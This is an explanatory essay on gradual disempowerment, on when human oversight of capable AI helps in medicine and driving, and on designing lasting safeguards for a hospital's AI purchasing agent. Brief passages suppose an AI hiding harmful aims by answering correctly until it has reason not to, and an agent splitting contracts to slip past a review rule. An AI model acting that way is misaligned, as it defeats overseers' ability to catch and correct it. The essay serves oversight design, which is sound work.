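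### Do votes, property and law depend on labour?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would still have power. People would still own the companies, land and computers, and if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. If they did, competition from new copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the proceeds. The paper also argues that heads of government would still hold their offices, and that even if AI produced most culture, people with money would decide what succeeded.

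To show that everyone loses power, Kulveit and colleagues must therefore also show that the owners and officials lose control of what they nominally own and run. The critic who wrote the reply finds this hard to believe if AI reliably does what people want. The critic argues that the people in charge could coordinate, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. Without data, the critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

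The same reply also describes a more convincing version of the scenario it criticises. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and their systems are subtly unhelpful but don't seek power. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful AI use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

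The reply makes a much stronger case that human owners and leaders would keep their power than that everyone else would. It accepts that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital and that states would lose some of their incentive to look after citizens. Both sides therefore expect ordinary people to lose much of their power, and they disagree mainly about whether an elite would keep its own.

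Pensioners show that people can keep political power after they stop working. In many democracies they are among the groups that politicians are most careful not to offend. But they live among workers who expect to draw the same pensions one day, and the state that pays them still depends on human soldiers, police and tax officials. No country has tested whether votes alone are enough to protect a population whose labour its government hardly needs.

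Votes and property rights also need someone to enforce them. An election removes a president only if the people around him stop taking his orders, and a title deed is worth little if the police ignore it. But formal rules help people coordinate a refusal to obey. After the assembly voted in Seoul, every soldier knew that the order had lost its legal basis and had reason to expect that others would stop obeying too. Law and labour supported each other there, so neither deserves sole credit for the outcome.

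The critics also argue that society can wait, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand and solve once it appears. This is a good reason not to legislate in detail now, but it is less convincing as a reason to delay protecting the check that human labour provides. Workers can bargain for new protections most easily while others still need their work, and they will have less to bargain with if they wait until the loss is obvious.

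### Evidence from resource-rich states

Some governments, such as those of oil states, already have a large income that depends little on their citizens' work. If being needed protects people, citizens of these states should have less political power than similar people elsewhere. Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Exports of oil and other minerals were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, but farm exports were not. This fits the argument, because farming usually needs many more workers to produce the same income.

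Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that growing reliance on resources didn't make countries more authoritarian, and in some of their tests it was associated with more democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm to democracy began only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil and began to receive directly the profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

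If Andersen and Ross are right, AI's effect on democracy will depend partly on who receives the income it generates. A government that owned or heavily taxed its country's AI industry would be in roughly the position of an oil state. A government whose companies rent AI from abroad might stay poor and continue to need its taxpayers. Taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, would protect people's incomes but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

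Norway has remained a democracy with a huge oil income. It was already a stable democracy when companies found its first large oil field in 1969, so the timing of the discovery may matter as much as the income. Norwegians also kept working and paying tax. The comparison with oil states could understate the danger from AI, because those states still need people to run the ministries and serve in the army. It could also overstate the danger, because many oil states were poor and had weak institutions to begin with.

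### The case for slow change and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will make human labour unnecessary. A new AI method affects society only after people have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

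"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that as AI takes over tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. The paper favours audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs over having a person approve every action. It argues that requiring approval usually turns the person into a rubber stamp, or makes the system lose out to a less safe competitor. It also argues that markets would encourage control, since badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Its example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was both the most careful of four companies and the most successful.

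This is a strong reply to gradual disempowerment, because it implies that people would have time to adapt and describes the jobs they would have. It is a weaker reply to the argument about coups, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, and a leader planning a coup would need AI only in a few institutions, such as the army and security services, rather than throughout the economy. Human control can also mean control by very few humans. If 20 people supervise the systems that replaced 1,000 soldiers, people remain in control, but the number who could refuse has fallen by 98%. Narayanan and Kapoor do regard concentrated power as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and they recommend decentralisation.

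Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) have since applied their view to software engineering, the occupation where AI is furthest along. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, they argue that the evidence from software is already enough to reject the idea that AI replaces workers once it passes some threshold of ability. But employment is an incomplete measure of workers' leverage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, more people were reviewing code than before, yet a growing share of changes went unreviewed. Engineers can keep their jobs but know less about what they are helping to build, which leaves them less able to leak information about harmful projects or refuse to work on them.

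The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and will soon be capable enough to make these limits irrelevant. Narayanan (2026) said in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the normal-technology view holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and that he wasn't losing sleep over self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *at a glance*, includes one from August with early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research, which makes a discontinuity more plausible. But that declaration is about the pace of AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about how slowly everyone else changes.

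### What would count as evidence?

Researchers have measured how much code AI writes, how often people review it and how oil income relates to democracy, but they have not measured a loss of political power caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor did make testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The recent tie between professional forecasters and the best bots is only just consistent with this. They also predict that AI won't be much better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, which matters for any coup that relies on persuasion.

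Other observations would bear on the arguments more directly:

| What to watch | Would support the concern | Would support the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Public revenue | Taxes on wages shrink, and governments then cut services that voters want to keep | Taxes on wages shrink, and voters still win a share of the new income |
| Strikes | Strikes in automated industries stop winning concessions | Workers who supervise AI can still halt production |
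| Armed forces | Far fewer people have to cooperate in a domestic operation | Separate groups of people must still authorise and carry it out |
| Leaks and refusals | They decline in automated agencies while misconduct continues | Auditors and remaining staff still expose misconduct |
| Owners of capital | They can no longer direct or understand their own AI-run companies | They overrule their AI systems when they want to |

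The last row separates the two versions of the concern, because owners would lose control only if everyone were losing power. In the fourth row, a decline in leaks is ambiguous by itself, since it could mean that an agency is behaving better or that nobody is left who would leak.

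## Should people stay involved where AI already does better?

Oversight that exists to catch an AI's mistakes loses its purpose once the AI rarely makes them, and keeping people involved anyway can do harm. A reviewer may overrule a correct answer, a patient may wait months for a specialist when software could have examined her the same day, and a human driver may hit a cyclist whom an automated car would have avoided. The leverage that soldiers and officials have over their leaders is a good reason to keep people in some jobs, but it does not help a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis. Medicine and driving are good tests of this objection because researchers in both fields have compared AI directly with people, and mistakes in either can kill.

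### Diagnosis

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its opinion as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

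The comparison was somewhat lopsided. The doctors were generalists working alone, while MAI-DxO consists of several AI agents that work together much like a panel of doctors, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). A panel of human specialists might have come much closer to the system's performance. The cases were also simulated, so the study can't show whether real patients would have done better. They came from a journal, which publishes difficult cases because they ended in an instructive diagnosis, so they reveal little about how often the system would send healthy people for needless tests. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

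Other studies differ on which part of diagnosis AI does best. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarised a *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. It suggested that AI might be most useful early in diagnosis, when information is limited, but only as an aid until trials on patients confirm the results. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), however, reported a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models were good at the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the symptoms.

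In Microsoft's study, the AI's lead was larger on the very hard cases (47 points) than on the typical ones (33 points), although people often assume that human experts keep their advantage on unusual cases. A disease that a general practitioner sees once in a career may appear in hundreds of the papers a model learned from. These cases were rare but not novel, because each had precedents and a known answer.

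### Doctors and AI together

Hospitals could let the AI advise and the doctor decide, but such combinations have a poor record where the AI is better by itself. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better alone, though people who were better than the AI did benefit from its help. Most of the experiments used much older AI, and combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions.

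Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and the half who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the rest. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Radiologists in a study by Alex Moehring did no better with an AI tool, even though the tool outperformed most of them. Moehring suggests that hospitals might do better to automate the decisions where the AI is confident and send radiologists the harder ones, according to Wharton. Hospitals could also train an AI on information that the doctor hasn't seen. It might be slightly less accurate, but its opinion would add more to the doctor's own.

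A Swedish trial of breast screening tested something close to the first idea on more than 100,000 women. Software scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 29% more cancers than the usual double reading, with 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial didn't measure what the software would have achieved alone.

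### Medical AI without a clinician

US law does not require a doctor to check everything a medical AI produces. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on such software in January 2026, but this condition is in the statute itself. Like the EU's oversight rule for high-risk AI, it requires that a person be able to review the output but does not ensure that anyone will.

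Software that doesn't meet the condition can still reach patients, but the FDA regulates it as a device. An AI could therefore lose its exemption if it became more accurate but its reasoning became harder to follow.

In 2018, the FDA authorised the first AI to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The system, IDx-DR, checks photographs taken at an ordinary clinic for eye damage from diabetes. If it finds any, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with the eye disease and 90% of those without it. The FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so requiring a specialist for every screening would leave many people unscreened. The authorisation excludes pregnant patients and people with certain existing eye problems, whom the clinic has to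 send elsewhere.

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI took over. A fixed number of checks is better than a vague promise to step back once confidence grows, but 250 is a small sample. Even if all 250 were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 12,000 wrong prescriptions per million renewals.

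### Waymo's record on city streets

The evidence is stronger in driving, because cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already carry passengers on public roads. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. On these figures, a law requiring human drivers would have led to about 840 more injury crashes over the same distance.

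The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found nearly the same reduction in an earlier, smaller data set. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warned that the federal reporting system could not monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

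Both comparisons use the average human driver, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted. Waymo would prefer to add a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only about three in 271 million miles.

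A person supervising the AI from behind the wheel would not necessarily make these cars even safer, because IIHS warns of the same inattention and excessive trust among drivers of partly automated cars.

### Construction zones, blackouts and remote staff

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all traffic. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. The cars could still use surface streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*,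 2026).

The ban does not contradict the 82% figure, because the human benchmark behind that figure excludes freeways. The incidents would not have changed the figure even on city streets, because it counts only crashes with injuries, and Waymo said that nobody crashed or was hurt, according to Fortune. Such statistics omit cars that drive among road workers and happen to miss them. Analysts also see a limit in Waymo's data because the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and construction can make those maps wrong overnight.

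Most human drivers easily understand a line of cones. This reverses the pattern in Microsoft's study, where the AI's lead was biggest in unusual cases. An organisation therefore has to find out which cases are unfamiliar to its AI, and people may find those cases easy.

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to remote staff, who look through the car's cameras and answer or suggest a path. The car still does the driving. This is need-based oversight, since the staff usually see only the situations the car sends them. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time, for about 3,000 cars. Remote help did not keep the cars out of the construction zones, perhaps because the cars did not detect that they needed it.

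Staffing that suits an average day can also fail when one event makes many cars need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but many sent requests for confirmation first. The requests formed a backlog, and stationary cars added to the congestion. If each of 3,000 cars normally needs one minute of help an hour, the fleet needs 50 hours of work every hour, which 70 people can manage. If a blackout quadrupled the requests, Waymo would need at least 200 people immediately.

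### The same mistake in every copy

Defenders of human involvement point out that a model's blind spot endangers patients in every hospital that uses the model, not just one doctor's patients. Cars that share software can also share a flaw. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them had driven past stopped school buses. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check because it would have the same blind spot.

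A less accurate person can therefore still be useful if her mistakes differ from the AI's. Suppose an AI wrongly answers 1% of yes-or-no diagnostic questions and a doctor 5%, and their errors are independent. Among 10,000 patients, they will disagree about 590, of which the AI will be right about 495, and they will both be wrong about only five.

| Who settles disagreements | Wrong diagnoses per 10,000 patients |
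|---|---|
| The doctor | 500 |
| The AI | 100 |
| A further test that is always right | 5 |

The doctor greatly reduces errors if a disagreement leads to another test, but if she simply has the last word, the hospital gains nothing from the AI. This may partly explain why combinations of people and AI did so badly in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The further tests also cost money and can harm patients, so preventing 95 errors has to justify testing 590 people.

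The argument from repeated mistakes supports an independent check, which need not be human. A model from another company might do, but it may be less independent than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one standard test, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models. People's errors are correlated too. Doctors, for example, learn from the same textbooks. A developer that finds a fault can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas retraining every doctor in a country takes years.

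### Unfamiliar cases and the system's aims

An average can also hide poor performance on unfamiliar cases. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while people err on 5% and 10%. If one case in 100 is unfamiliar, the AI's overall error rate is about 1.4% and people's is about 5%. The AI is better on average, though it errs four times as often as people on the unfamiliar cases. If something like a new disease raises the share of unfamiliar cases above about 12%, the AI becomes worse overall, even though the error rates on each kind of case stay the same.

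This is a good reason to keep people for the unfamiliar cases, but it gives them no role in the other 99%. It helps only if someone can tell in time which cases are unfamiliar. IDx-DR's authorisation does this with a list of patients to exclude, and California did it by closing a whole type of road to Waymo. Both regulators limited where the AI could work rather than asking a person to approve each decision. The argument fails if people are no better than the AI at the unfamiliar cases, and Microsoft's results are a reason not to assume that people are better.

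Past accuracy is also weak evidence about a system's aims. Microsoft tested a version of MAI-DxO tuned to keep costs down, and it scored 81% on the hard cases, two points below the best result. A hospital that installed it would be deciding how much a correct diagnosis is worth, and a patient who saw only the accuracy score would not know that. A system with harmful aims could be even harder to spot, because it might answer correctly until it had a reason not to. Checking each diagnosis would not reliably reveal those aims, since nearly all the diagnoses would be right. This is a stronger reason to have people who examine the system and can withdraw it than to have a doctor sign every result.

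### Responsibility and the right to a human decision

Companies can take responsibility for an AI's decisions. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. Traffic law has been slower to adapt. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, state law has let officers send a notice to the company instead.

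Company liability works best when the harm is obvious and easy to trace, as in a car crash. It works less well for a missed cancer that a patient discovers three years later, after several clinics and software updates. For some decisions, money is also a poor substitute for personal responsibility. A family deciding whether to end a relative's life support may reasonably want a doctor who takes responsibility for the advice. Keeping a doctor only to have someone to blame is much harder to defend, particularly if she makes the results worse.

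People may have a right to a human decision even when it is less accurate. The case for this right is strong when the decision depends on values, such as whether a few more months of life are worth a painful treatment. A more accurate forecast would inform that choice but not settle it. The case is weak in driving, because a passenger who insists on a human driver also puts pedestrians at risk without their consent.

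When a diagnosis affects only the patient, she should probably have the right to decide whether to get a human opinion. A hospital could offer one to anyone who asked and give everyone else the AI's answer sooner. It would still have to pay for enough doctors to meet the demand and give them enough routine cases to keep their skills.

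## How can a deployment stay safe when the AI no longer needs people?

An organisation that wants people to stay involved once its AI can work without them has to find out which safeguards depend on the AI's failures and give each one another reason to exist. Purchasing is a good example because it includes both routine orders and a few that can commit an organisation for years.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent handles about 2,000 orders a month, from gloves to scanner parts. It completes 1,880 alone, and three human buyers finish the 120 it gets stuck on, such as a request for a discontinued product or an offer from an unknown supplier. The example is invented but realistic. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI could make hospital inventory counting obsolete* that the research firm Gartner was telling hospital supply chiefs to prepare for supply rooms in which AI tracks the stock and triggers reorders.

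### The dependency audit

In a dependency audit, staff apply the "tomorrow" test to every safeguard in a deployment. They write down why each one works today and whether it would still work if the agent were as good as the best human buyer.

| Safeguard | What makes it work today | Survives a better agent? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers see unusual orders | The agent can't complete them | No | Send listed kinds of order to a buyer by rule |
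| A clerk phones each new supplier | The agent can't finish the registration | No | Have the payment system reject unverified suppliers |
| The head of procurement negotiates long contracts | The agent negotiates badly | No | Reserve these contracts for her |
| Buyers know how to order by hand | They practise on the orders the agent can't complete | No | Hold drills without the agent |
| A test report says the agent can't strike its own deals | The current model failed the test | No | Give the claim an expiry date |
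| A buyer approves orders over $5,000 | Hospital policy | Yes, but perhaps without much attention | Pay for review time and plant errors |
| The bank enforces a monthly spending cap | The bank's settings | Yes | Keep it |
| Finance compares orders, deliveries and invoices | Accounting rules | Yes | Keep it independent of the agent |

Five of the eight safeguards depend on the agent's failures, so a better agent would remove them without anybody deciding to.

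Agents need less help as they improve. In Anthropic's report on agent autonomy, Claude Code's success rate on the company's hardest internal tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and lacked a password or some other access in 12%. A more capable agent may need less help choosing an approach, but it will still need a password to log in.

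Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, offer a form that suits this audit. For each method of supervision, an organisation records what the method is, when it operates, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it needs to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Any reliance on the AI's weakness belongs under the conditions. For the clerk's phone calls, the hospital would write that they work only while the agent cannot register a supplier itself.

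They also suggest a simple measure of supervision: coverage × detection × remediation. If the hospital's rules send 90% of bad orders to a buyer, she notices 70% of those, and the hospital can stop or reverse 80% of the ones she notices, supervision prevents about half the harm (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50). Measuring each step is useful because it can reveal a weak step that a claim of "human review" would hide.

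The form takes little work, but nobody has shown that filling it in makes a deployment safer. Manheim and Homewood add a five-level scale of maturity. At the top level, an organisation must publicly document its safeguards before it uses the system, even internally. A hospital that documents its supervision thoroughly could still supervise badly. The form's main benefit is that a manager who has signed the sentence about the clerk's phone calls knows what to replace when the agent improves.

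### Limits based on authority

The simplest replacement for the agent's weakness is a limit on what it may do, because the limit stays the same when the agent gets better. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol for proving who may approve a transaction. In its example, a manager called Jane lets an agent pay approved vendors within limits of $5,000 and $25,000. To make a $3,800 payment, the agent receives a one-time credential and never has general access to the company's bank account. A proposed $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs approval from Jane and a second person. Their approval covers only that transaction, so the agent's next proposal faces the same limits as before. If approvals carried over, a run of good proposals could gradually give the agent permission to spend more.

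The hospital needs a monthly cap as well as a limit per order, because an agent that may spend $5,000 on each of 2,000 orders a month can spend $10 million. If the hospital normally spends $1.2 million a month, the cap might be $1.5 million. It also has to cover any other agents that the purchasing agent starts. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, does this by charging every sub-agent's spending to its parent's budget. The payment system should check the total just before it releases the money, because orders that each fit under the cap when the agent prepared them may together exceed it.

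Delays give people time to notice a mistake. The hospital could hold the first payment to any new supplier for two working days. Under the rules in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), if nobody answers a request for approval in time, the software cancels the action or keeps holding it. A hospital about to run out of blood bags can't wait two days, so it also needs an emergency route in which a named person on call can approve the order.

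The people who want fewer interruptions should not control an agent's limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the thresholds for review in a table that a governance council owns, so developers cannot raise them to make the agent run more smoothly. The paper also bars agents from taking consequential actions on instructions found in retrieved content, such as a supplier's email.

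A system outside the agent should enforce limits on what the agent can do. In one scenario from *Think Before You Act* (2026), a purchasing agent refers a $45,000 order to a manager because the order is irreversible and above a $10,000 threshold. Neither reason depends on the agent being unsure, so the safeguard can work even when the agent is confident. But the agent decides which rules apply, which makes the safeguard only as reliable as the agent's reasoning. A payment system that refuses the order would not depend on that reasoning.

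Anthropic used an external limit when it had Claude run a small shop (*Project Vend*, 2025). Claude could research suppliers online but couldn't pay them, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. Anthropic replaced the model twice and the shop largely stopped losing money, but the limit remained. In another experiment, Anthropic let agents trade real goods for its staff without human approval of any deal, so the shop's limit was a design choice.

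Strict limits can block a lot of useful work. Some business customers of Cursor, a coding tool, used to block roughly 40% of their agents' actions. Now that Cursor has an automated reviewer, about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The two figures measure different things and come from the vendor, but they help explain why managers loosen limits. The hospital can reduce that pressure by checking which blocked orders were harmless and adjusting the rules that blocked them, instead of raising every threshold.

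### Preferring what the hospital can undo

The hospital can also tell the agent to prefer reversible purchases, such as a three-month contract over a three-year one, or payment on delivery over payment in advance. This preference costs money. If a supplier offers 3% off $200,000 of yearly supplies for a three-year commitment, declining the offer costs the hospital $6,000 a year.

Asking people only about irreversible actions could keep their workload small. Anthropic estimated in its autonomy report that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. A purchasing agent would probably take irreversible actions more often.

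Some actions only look reversible. The hospital can cancel an order for a scarce drug within minutes, but the supplier may have sold the stock to someone else by the time anyone notices the mistake. Manheim and Homewood stress that repair works only if someone detects the failure and can still reverse it, as banks do with some fraudulent payments.

They also accept that supervision is sometimes impossible. An electricity utility's agent may buy power in a market that sets a new price every five minutes, which leaves no time for a person to consider each purchase. The utility then has to rely on limits it set beforehand, such as a maximum price and volume. If it can't work out adequate limits, it shouldn't give the agent the job.

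### Decisions reserved for people

Some orders should go to a person even if the AI makes no mistakes. In the purchasing example in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), routine reorders go through automatically, but a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director. She sees the terms, the evidence about the supplier and the rule that triggered the review, and she can approve, reject or change the deal.

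The hospital should write down why it reserves such a decision. An exclusive contract makes patients dependent on one company for years, and the board has to answer to them for that, however good the terms are. Similarly, if there isn't enough intravenous fluid for every department, an agent may forecast demand perfectly, but somebody still has to decide whose operations to postpone.

An AI's mistakes are a reason for people to check its work only while it keeps making them, though the reason can look lasting. During Project Vend, an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead. Claude and a second AI acting as its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Their mistake was a good reason for people to read contracts in 2025, but that reason would not apply to a model that knew the law.

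Each reserved decision slows the hospital down, so the list should be short. The agent or a supplier may also find ways around it. For example, if only contracts longer than a year need the director's decision, either could propose 11-month contracts that renew automatically, so the rule has to count renewals toward a contract's length.

### Giving reviewers time and authority

Reserving a decision for someone achieves little if she has no time to think about it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI for long periods wears down the attention and skill needed to do it well. They want developers and employers to treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the agent's capabilities. They propose measures such as giving overseers breaks, rotating them between tasks, using reviewers who gain nothing from approving the agent's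 work, and removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

Suppose the hospital's rules require a person to review 100 orders a month and allow 45 minutes for each, or 75 hours in total. The hospital could commit to keeping at least two trained buyers, even in months when the agent makes no mistakes. At $80,000 each, they would cost $160,000 a year, or just under $7 for each of the agent's 24,000 orders. Their contracts should base pay on time spent reviewing, because paying for correct results gets more expensive as errors become rarer. A buyer's refusal should stand unless someone more senior overrules it in writing.

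Research on attention supports limits on workload. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, described a study in which busy airport baggage screeners began to miss more threats after ten minutes. It added that breaks generally help. Buyers work more slowly than screeners, so the hospital should not copy the ten-minute figure, but it could keep buyers from reviewing orders all day.

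Sending every action to a reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. In simulations from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), past a certain point, giving a reviewer more actions to check let more dangerous ones through. This is weak evidence by itself, since the reviewer was simulated and all the experiments used the same 125 actions, but it is consistent with how people treated Claude Code's permission requests.

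Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the agent's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. People who saw a wrong answer from the AI adopted it more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer did not show the same overreliance. The head of procurement could write two sentences on whether the hospital should depend on a supplier before opening the agent's recommendation. This takes a few minutes, though a busy reviewer may learn to write something vague.

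Most of the measures Mitchell and colleagues list come from earlier research on automation, and a few are new. They have not tested the whole package on AI agents. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Their proposal to save people's attention for "decisions that genuinely require human judgement" needs to be more precise. If that means decisions the AI can't make well, the list of such decisions will shrink with every new model. The hospital should define the list by its reasons for wanting a person to decide.

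### Planted errors

The hospital can measure whether buyers are paying attention by planting errors, such as an order for ten times the usual quantity. For years, airport X-ray machines have similarly projected images of guns, knives and bombs onto a small share of passengers' bags and recorded whether the screener notices. One reason for this is that people tend to overlook rare things. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when only 2% of images contain one than when half do.

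The best evidence that these scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items hidden in their bags, and screeners found the items in 79% of these tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

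Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected threats per screener to compare screeners roughly, with 70% of the variation in scores reflecting real differences. Scores that have consequences for an individual should be more reliable, which took 214 threats on average. Scores also became less reliable as average hit rates approached 90%, because most screeners then had similar scores. Hit rates may have risen because screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the images.

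The hospital has far fewer chances to test people. If it planted errors in 2.9% of its 100 monthly reviews, the rate at this airport, it would need almost three years to collect 100 results. Planting errors in one in ten reviews would cut that to ten months, but the results would show only how the whole team was doing. If the team caught 80 of the 100 errors, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. That estimate is precise enough to detect a collapse in attention, but not to rank three buyers.

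Poorly made tests teach the wrong skill. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A hospital could avoid some of these problems by basing its planted orders on its own past mistakes. It must also make sure the ordering system cancels every planted order, even if a buyer approves it.

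Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that employers may instead use the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well. Buser and colleagues would keep covert tests as well, partly because screeners may relax once the machine confirms that a suspicious image was not one of its own. The hospital's equivalent would be an occasional fake supplier who applies through the normal channels.

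### Drills without the agent

Buyers currently practise ordering by hand on the 120 orders that the agent can't complete. Once the agent can complete those too, the hospital will have to arrange practice for them. It might switch the agent off for one unannounced day each quarter, and name in advance who can call a real shutdown.

A drill can reveal problems that don't show up in a written plan. Suppose the agent handles about 95 orders each working day and a buyer can process 30 a day by hand. Three buyers would nearly keep up, but the staffing floor of two would leave about 35 orders undone every day. The hospital would need a higher floor, a list of orders that can wait, or an agreement to borrow staff. When the agent returns to service after a real failure, it could spend its first days only recommending orders, while buyers compare its suggestions with their own.

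Drills slow ordering and require some overtime. The evidence that they preserve skill is indirect and comes mostly from research on how skills fade without practice. They would be useful however good the agent became, because even a perfect agent stops working in a power cut or a cyberattack. Drills fail when managers announce them early and staff place extra orders the day before, or when managers hold them only on quiet days.

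### Checking what arrives

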